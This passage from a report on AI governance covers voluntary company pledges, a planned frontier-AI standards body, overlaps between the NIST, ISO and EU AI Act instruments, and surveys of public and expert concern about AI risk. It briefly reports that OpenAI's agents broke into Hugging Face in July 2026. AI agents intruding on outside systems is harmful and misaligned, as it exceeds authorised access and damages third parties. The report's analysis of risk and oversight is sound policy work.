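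A company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually faces no penalty, and companies are free not to sign. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call. The Cato Institute points out that today's leading developers negotiated the White House accord, but that a new competitor could ignore it and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually apply to them. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

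Repeated promises make this problem worse. Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had already made the White House commitments, and Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both of those and the Paris call. A database that counts every pledge would list three for each of these four companies, even though some of the promises are the same. New announcements can also draw attention away from whether companies kept their earlier promises. Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this page as a model.

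They suggest that governments word commitments precisely, adapt them to each company's role and require public evidence. They also propose that companies report on each commitment after six months. The 2024 pledge on sexual images was partly adapted to companies' roles, since it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties for their different platforms. By these criteria, the Seoul commitments were better designed than the White House ones of 2023, because outsiders could check the central promise on a known date. The White House accord is weaker on public evidence, although its auditor could be a stricter check than anything in the earlier pledges.

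### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would define what such promises mean in practice. According to news reports, it did not yet exist in late September 2026, although some headlines described the companies as creating or launching it.

| Date in 2026 | Report |
|---|---|
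| July | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a US-backed standards body |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that the companies are working on one |
| 24 September | The companies hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 |
| 28 September | It is still a plan |

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports the July proposal, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation. People familiar with the plan gave the launch target to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The last entry is from Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the companies have launched the body since then.

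*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) summarises The Information's report that SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide which auditors are qualified. SAFA would also define how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. This could fill the gap in the White House accord, which requires robust controls and an auditor but defines neither.

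The founders had not decided who would belong to SAFA or whether it would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some people involved in the plan doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some critics fear that the largest companies could use the standards to keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

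SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. FINRA has power because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. The three AI companies originally sought a body with government backing too. 李 reports that the White House considered one and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that Huang considers safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

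Without a law that requires membership, SAFA could expel a developer that broke its rules but could not stop it from releasing models. Its standards would then depend on the same things as earlier pledges, unless customers, insurers or a later statute made compliance a condition of doing business.

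## How the instruments overlap and refer to one another

New AI instruments often repeat what older ones already require. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) sorts the contents of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into eight subjects, including risk assessment, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release. All three instruments cover all eight subjects, but this is partly because Dhiman chose subjects that the instruments share.

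The overlap shrinks as the comparison becomes more detailed. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in its main annex, and NIST's profile for generative AI lists more than 200 suggested actions. Dhiman describes an earlier comparison, written for intelligent transport systems, that merged the same three instruments into 12 controls. Depending on the level of detail, someone could count eight requirements in these texts, 12, or hundreds. More instruments probably mean more distinct requirements, but many of the additions are variations on a few common duties.

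### Layers, anchors and hooks

*Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit that the non-profit Partnership on AI wrote with Microsoft, is an attempt to map these relationships. Its "stack" ranks types of instrument by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle, and detailed industry standards at the bottom.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the US think tank Brookings, reports that the stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Neither the briefing nor Partnership on AI's summary of the toolkit gives a rule for deciding when a type of instrument deserves its own layer. The increase is weak evidence of growth in requirements, because splitting "legislation" into national and state laws, for example, would add a layer without adding any laws. The number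 was also still open to revision in April 2026, when the organisers of a discussion of the draft asked participants which layers to add or merge.

The toolkit's map is a grid with the layers as rows and themes such as transparency as columns. A theme with many laws but few technical standards would show up as a gap. However, the map covers only selected developments, mostly since 2023, and leaves out important rules for particular sectors, so a cell can be empty even when a relevant instrument exists. The themes come from the OECD's principles and NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Neither has a separate heading for loss of control, so the map could easily hide that topic under "safety".

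An "anchor" is an instrument that others build on, and a "hook" is one that connects an anchor to another layer or theme. An instrument can be both, as with the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code, which is an anchor for instruments on identifying and managing risks and a hook when it connects to the EU AI Act's transparency duties.

Some of these connections matter much more than others:

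- **Shared wording.** The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both follow the OECD's definition of an AI system. This makes the texts easier to compare but does not make compliance with one count towards the other.
- **A legal defence.** Colorado's original AI Act let companies base a defence on following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, which ended that connection without any change to the two documents.
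- **A presumption of conformity.** Harmonised European standards carry this under the AI Act, while ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

Anchors can also save work. Comparing every pair among *n* instruments takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 105 for 15 instruments, while comparing each of the others with a single anchor takes 14. But two instruments can both correspond to the anchor and still differ from each other, so the 14 crosswalks contain less information than the 105. Participants in the April discussion also warned of "anchor inflation", in which every issuer treats its own instrument as the anchor and most of the saving disappears.

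### Testing before release in four instruments

The table shows how the test of the triage chatbot, which missed 12 of 400 emergencies (3%), fits four instruments. In this hypothetical example, a company built the chatbot for hospitals using another developer's language model and ran the test before release. Dhiman's crosswalk covers all of the instruments except the G7 code.

| Instrument | Testing before release | Who would test | Who sets the pass mark | Penalty for not testing |
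|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure and Manage functions | Test before deployment and regularly during use | Any organisation that adopts the framework | That organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001, controls on the AI life cycle | Define and document how to verify and validate the system | The organisation seeking certification | That organisation | Possible loss of the certificate |
| G7 code, first action | Evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment, using internal and independent testing | The developer of the underlying model | No pass mark | None |
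| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Test before the system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The company that provides the chatbot | That company, to suit the intended purpose | Fines, once the duties apply |

The chatbot company can use the same test report for NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, so it would not need to run the test three times. The report would describe the 400 records, the method and the 12 errors.

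The report would be of little use under the G7 code, which is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The language model's developer may have tested whether the model helps people build weapons without testing whether it recognises a heart attack. The code's closest EU counterpart is the AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models and try to make them misbehave.

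The AI Act is also more explicit than the NIST framework that thresholds must be set in advance. If the company saw the 3% result and only then decided that anything below 5% was acceptable, it would fall short of the Act's rule.

An ISO auditor checks that a company has a sound testing procedure and follows it, while an EU regulator needs evidence about a specific system, such as a chatbot. Dhiman warns that an organisation-level control does not automatically meet a duty that applies to one system. A control may also match several legal duties only in part, and some duties may need more than one control.

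The chatbot can also be rated high-risk under one instrument and low-risk under another. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act's requirements apply however well the chatbot performs. Under the NIST framework, the company might have a nurse check every answer and conclude that the remaining risk is low. Dhiman recommends recording both conclusions instead of averaging them, which seems right because a favourable test result does not cancel a legal duty.

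Some crosswalks avoid these differences by being less precise. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches its own controls to the AI Act and the NIST framework by purpose rather than article by article. An engineer can use this mapping to see that safety tests belong under Measure, but it is not precise enough for a lawyer to establish that the company has complied. Tanner and colleagues record a suggestion that mapping a national framework to the NIST framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show companies that complying with one "largely satisfies the others". For testing, this is true at best of the paperwork.

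### Costs and benefits of having many instruments

Participants in the April discussion broadly agreed that the number of instruments was not itself a problem, but said poor coordination could make it one. Their remarks are anonymous opinions, so they show what policy specialists worry about but can't establish how serious the problem is.

Conflicting definitions are the best-documented problem. Dhiman shows that the AI Act assigns risk by list, NIST by measurement in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 through an organisation's own assessments. It is less clear that such differences force companies to break one rule to follow another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example of a real contradiction from environmental policy. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse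 gases that climate policy aims to reduce. Dhiman's comparison contains no AI equivalent. One participant in the April discussion also pointed out that countries can seem to diverge when they are moving in the same direction at different speeds.

There is less evidence on how much work it takes to reconcile the instruments. Some participants said that this work falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies. This is plausible because reading and comparing the documents takes about as long for a small company as for a large one. If it took 500 hours a year (an invented figure), it would use a quarter of one compliance officer's time but only 1% of the time of a team of 25. Schiff, who draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, adds that organisations may struggle to choose between competing standards. Dhiman leaves to future research how much duplicated work a shared set of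 controls would save.

A large number of standards is not always a burden. Schiff cites a count of more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and manufacturers evidently cope. Many of those standards cover separate things, such as a port or a wireless signal. AI management standards and frameworks overlap more, so a company has to work out whether it needs all of them.

Another worry is that companies and governments will choose the least demanding instrument or the weakest forum, a practice known as forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues show that it happens in other fields. Rich countries resisted dealing with intellectual property in a UN trade body and moved the subject first to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. For AI, they note only that leading companies took part in the OECD's expert group but did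 not seem to give UN forums the same priority, which is weak evidence that the companies were looking for easier rules. A company can choose only among voluntary instruments, since it cannot replace the AI Act with a G7 pledge.

The main benefit claimed for overlap between instruments is experimentation. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that duplicated efforts create natural experiments, in which some approaches succeed and others fail. Learning from these experiments requires comparable results, but Brookings found that the design of the G7 reporting framework limits comparability. Governments have tried many approaches, but there is little evidence yet on which ones reduce harm.

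The evidence for faster adaptation is a little better. Singapore set up a scheme that matches companies using AI with outside testers, who look for specific problems such as discrimination in hiring. Strong demand led to a programme for accrediting the testers, and neither step needed new legislation. This is one favourable example, and it is evidence of uptake rather than safety.

Having many separate instruments leaves room for stricter rules, which is the benefit with the clearest evidence. California and New York both passed laws on frontier safety frameworks without waiting for a national agreement. Participants in the April discussion warned that harmonisation could lead to the lowest common denominator. Either approach could therefore produce weak rules, because companies may pick the easiest of many instruments or governments may agree on a single undemanding one.

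### One central body or a network

Political scientists call a set of overlapping international institutions on the same issue a regime complex, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that the term fits AI. Cihon and colleagues had earlier used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether a central body should replace this arrangement.

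| Consideration | Which side it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Centralisation | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO |
| Cost and participation | Centralisation | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the budgets of poorer countries |
| Slowness and brittleness | Fragmentation | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
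| Wide membership or strict rules | Fragmentation | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Campaigners obtained a ban on landmines by moving to a new forum |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a bad one could be worse, because it would be hard to reform and could block better efforts. They recommend watching the existing institutions before deciding.

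The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Kerry and colleagues consider such proposals premature. They argue that AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and that no single government or organisation has the expertise to deal with all its uses. In a network of many institutions, others can continue when one fails, and smaller coalitions can act without waiting for everyone.

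Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected points. They admit that AI raises much broader policy questions than internet addresses do, and that the internet spread harmful information and later needed security fixes.

Another weakness of the analogy is that computer networks can connect because they share basic protocols, which supports having a few strong anchors as much as having many independent institutions. By the arithmetic behind Metcalfe's law, 10 institutions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, and each pair could have conflicting rules as well as share information.

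The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that central bodies take a long time to build, and both doubt that such a body could overcome the rivalry between powerful states. Kerry and colleagues write that no wide agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. The papers disagree mainly about whether separate institutions will coordinate fast enough on their own. Kerry and colleagues are optimistic, while Cihon and colleagues point out that coordination took decades in trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* treats fragmentation as a fact that companies must learn to deal with, but this doesn't settle whether fragmentation is good for safety.

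Cihon and colleagues proposed judging the existing institutions by whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. NIST's crosswalks to international standards and SC 42's growing list of liaison organisations are signs of coordination. Progress on filling gaps is less convincing, because standards on dangerous capabilities are lacking and US federal documents rarely mention interactions between AI systems.

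Conflict between rules is the hardest of the three to judge without regular monitoring. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the evidence regularly. In April 2026, participants in the Brookings discussion were still proposing, as a next step, to combine the OECD's databases and align them with the stack.

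## How public and expert concern about AI has changed

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since, both in the United States and on average across about 30 countries. AI researchers' support for more safety research had already risen before ChatGPT appeared, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have changed less than they appear to in some headline figures.

### American opinion since 2021

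The best series of US polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks people how they feel about the growing role of AI in everyday life. They can say that they are mainly concerned, mainly excited, or both in equal measure. The table gives the results from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
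| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. It first explained that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech. The results for 2021 and 2022 are so close that the change probably made little difference.

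In Pew Research Center's surveys, nearly all of the increase in Americans' concern about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023, although Pew describes Americans as increasingly worried "over the years". The share who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could be chance, because the 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

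OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey. By August 2023, millions of people had tried it, and two open letters from AI experts had made the news. The survey series can't separate the effects of ChatGPT and the letters. It also can't show the effect of the events of summer 2026, because the latest survey ended before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

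Concern about AI can rise in one group even when the average is stable. Young adults' concern has kept rising while their excitement has fallen, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

Chatbot use has grown among US adults even though many worry about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

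### The international series

Ipsos, a market research company, has surveyed people about AI every year since 2022. It asks whether products and services using AI make them nervous and, in a separate question, whether these make them excited, so a person can say yes to both. The figures up to 2025 come from Stanford HAI, and the 2026 figure comes from Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

| Year | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
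|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39% | – | 52% |
| 2023 | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| 2024 | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| 2025 | 52% | 53% | 59% |
| 2026 | 50% | – | – |

Nervousness rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, much like concern in the United States. The two organisations use different questions and samples, so the 2023 jump is unlikely to be due to either survey's wording or sampling.

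Small changes in the Ipsos averages mean little, because the list of countries varies from year to year. For 2025, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 53% of respondents across 30 countries were nervous about AI and 52% were excited. Each figure differs from Stanford HAI's by one percentage point, probably because Stanford HAI includes data for China that Ipsos supplied but may not have published.

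Until 2025, a growing number of people saw benefits in AI, even though more were also becoming nervous about it. That may now be changing. Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of the 28 countries included in both of its last two surveys, people had become less likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

### Differences between countries

Attitudes toward AI vary widely by region. In the 2026 survey, 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific region were excited about AI products, while 65% of North Americans were nervous about them. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Asia and Latin America are generally the most positive. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) also shows that Americans are unusually worried, with lower concern in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked.

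Japanese respondents were more positive about AI than British respondents. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents in Japan were excited about AI and 31% were anxious. In Britain, 29% were excited and 62% were nervous. Yet Japan passed a national AI law in 2025, while Britain has mostly relied on non-binding guidance.

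China also combines low worry about AI with a lot of policymaking. According to Stanford figures cited in *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), 83% of Chinese respondents in 2024 thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed, while the lowest was 36%, in the Netherlands. China's binding rules on generative AI had by then been in force for about a year. Singapore, which has 24 entries in AI-GED, is in a region that Stanford HAI ranks among the world's most optimistic about AI.

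### What people are worried about

People who tell pollsters that AI makes them nervous may be worried about their jobs, their privacy or the end of the world, so the table separates the main kinds of concern. The figures for researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each of these figures is the share of respondents who thought a scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

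| Concern | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | US adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Privacy | People in the Ipsos survey who trust companies that use AI to protect their data | 50% (2023) | 48% (2025) |
| False information | Researchers | 86% (2023) | 83% (2024) |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Researchers | 79% (2023) | 77% (2024) |
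| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | Researchers | – | 46% (2024) |
| Humans losing control of AI | US adults who think it at least somewhat likely | – | 63% (2025) |

Americans' worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown in the past two years, by more than sampling error is likely to explain, but their general concern about AI has not. This complicates the claim that concern drives safety instruments, because frontier safety frameworks and standards for testing robustness do not address fears of unemployment. Privacy laws and labels on AI-generated content address two other concerns, and only some safety instruments address the risk of AI escaping human control.

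Researchers worry most about the more familiar harms. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and 71% about inequality. All three figures were between 69% and 72% in the next survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. It is unclear whether respondents rated a scenario as very concerning because they thought it likely or because it would be terrible if it happened.

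A panel from a wider range of professions produced a less clear ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study that Hung and colleagues used to compare sectors, 272 experts named their top three concerns out of 24. They named weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

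### Concern and salience

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Someone can be very concerned about AI when a pollster brings it up but never think of it when choosing how to vote. For example, if 52% of voters said AI concerned them but only 1% (an invented figure) named it as the country's biggest problem, concern would be high and salience low. A politician would then risk little by ignoring the subject.

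The Pew and Ipsos questions measure how concerned people are about AI, but not how that concern ranks against prices, health care or crime. The same is true of an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, described in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In that poll, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If people treated that risk as an immediate danger, it would dominate US politics. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

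Surveys that ask researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is can give a different impression from surveys that ask what concerns them most. When AI Impacts asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer was 10%. But when another survey asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The samples and methods differ, but the results are compatible because a researcher can take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and still be more concerned about something else.

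Attention to the risk of extinction rose in summer 2026. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, people who predicted a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but their fears entered public debate after the Hugging Face attack. News coverage is weak evidence that the public considers an issue important, since a story can dominate the news for two weeks without changing anyone's priorities.

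### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, mostly with the same questions. In one question, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A second question, added in 2022, is how likely AI is to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

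| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | "Extremely bad" outcome: median (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% (14%) | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (9%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | – | 10% (18.3%) |

The respondent numbers are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the response rates are from its *FAQ*. The 2016 median is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It excluded some of these because it had invited those people by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the responses.

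As public concern about AI grew, researchers' estimates of the risk fell. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Part of the drop may come from the sample, because AI Impacts recruited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022.

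The median doubled from 5% to 10% in 2024 after a small shift in researchers' answers. Across all versions of the extinction question, the share who gave a probability of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people tend to answer with round numbers, this was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only two points.

Researchers' views on timing changed much more. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The forecast also depends on the question asked. For automating every occupation, the 2024 date was 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

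Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, then to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also found 68% support, but it defined safety research somewhat differently.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly gives each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the results were:

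- **General version**, on any future AI advances: median 5%, with 47% of researchers answering 10% or more.
- **Control version**, on humans being unable to control advanced AI: median 10%, with 51% answering 10% or more.
- **Time-limited version**, on AI advances within the next 100 years: median 5%, with 41% answering 10% or more.

The first two medians can't both be right, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The median differed as much between the two wordings as it did between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so a trend is only worth reporting if the question stays the same.

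Another experiment, described in the AI Impacts FAQ, produced a far larger effect. The researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of exactly six would turn 5% into one in 20 million. AI Impacts notes that this result has appeared only once and doubts that it would hold widely. Still, it suggests that the exact percentages are not very reliable.

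The choice of experts matters too. In a 2022 forecasting project that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. And researchers disagree even within the same survey. In the December 2024 results, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

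### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers AI Impacts invites to take its surveys don't reply. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that people who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, which would make the field look more worried than it is.

AI Impacts has good evidence that people keen to raise the alarm don't account for its 2023 result. The invitation didn't mention risk, respondents received about $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. The response rate has since fallen to 10%, which leaves more room for bias in the latest figures.

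Surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The AI Impacts sample probably also underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

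Two small polls from autumn 2026 give some idea of opinion after that summer's events. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in early October. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, though almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts found them divided. Three mathematics professors at one university put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence for it very weak. The polls can't show whether opinion had changed because neither repeated an earlier question.

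### Experts compared with the public

AI experts are much more positive than the public about AI's overall effects. In a 2025 Pew report cited by Portfolio, 56% of US experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults.

Experts also expect AI to advance faster than the public does. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. So the public's greater pessimism doesn't come from expecting more powerful AI. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, or because people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to choose careers in it.

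### Open letters and staff warnings

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter. The statement was much easier for them to sign because it did not call for a halt to any work.

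Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. One of his posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

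Several current and former employees of AI companies have given numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction. Most of the estimates below come from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Nanda's comes from Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

| Person | Employer | Estimate | Period or condition |
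|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Above 10% | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they cover different periods and one applies only if governments and companies fail to act. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) attributes his 50% figure to the development of AI systems smarter than humans.

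People who speak out are also not a random sample. Nanda and Irving appeared in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which had published 12 of its 22 recordings. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large selection effects can be. Before an event on the subject at Harvard University, people who had chosen to attend gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although the event's organisers had changed the question slightly.

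Open letters don't show how many researchers share their views. If 1,000 researchers signed one, they would make up 5% of the roughly 20,000 whom AI Impacts contacts. The other 95% might agree with it, reject it or never have seen it. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who chose "much slower" was 9%, up from 5% the year before, but a reader who knew only the open letters would probably have guessed a much higher figure.

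Staff statements are still useful evidence about the companies because surveys tend to miss the researchers who work there. Employees may know of test results that outsiders have not seen, but they may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

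## Whether new instruments follow concern

The Igarapé Institute concludes that the surge in measures against AI risk is "positively connected" to growing concern among political decision-makers, technology companies, research institutions and the public. The yearly figures provide little support for this. The number of new instruments in AI-GED rose by two thirds in 2022, when American concern barely changed, and fell slightly in 2023, when concern rose sharply.

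The institute did not test whether new instruments follow concern. It compared the number of entries per country with four indicators (human capital, internet access, economic competitiveness and AI readiness), none of which measures concern. It found that the 15 most competitive countries have 51% of the entries, or nearly 60% according to another page. This pattern fits an economic motive at least as well as public concern. The institute also attributes the small number of instruments before 2017 partly to low concern in government and industry, but gives no figures to support this.

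### A test on four years

AI-GED and Pew's US survey overlap for four years. The table shows the number of new instruments alongside the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI. The survey figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | New instruments | Difference from the mean (84) | Concerned | Difference from the mean (44.5) | Product of differences |
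|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | −24 | 37% | −7.5 | 180 |
| 2022 | 101 | +17 | 38% | −6.5 | −110.5 |
| 2023 | 98 | +14 | 52% | +7.5 | 105 |
| 2024 | 77 | −7 | 51% | +6.5 | −45.5 |

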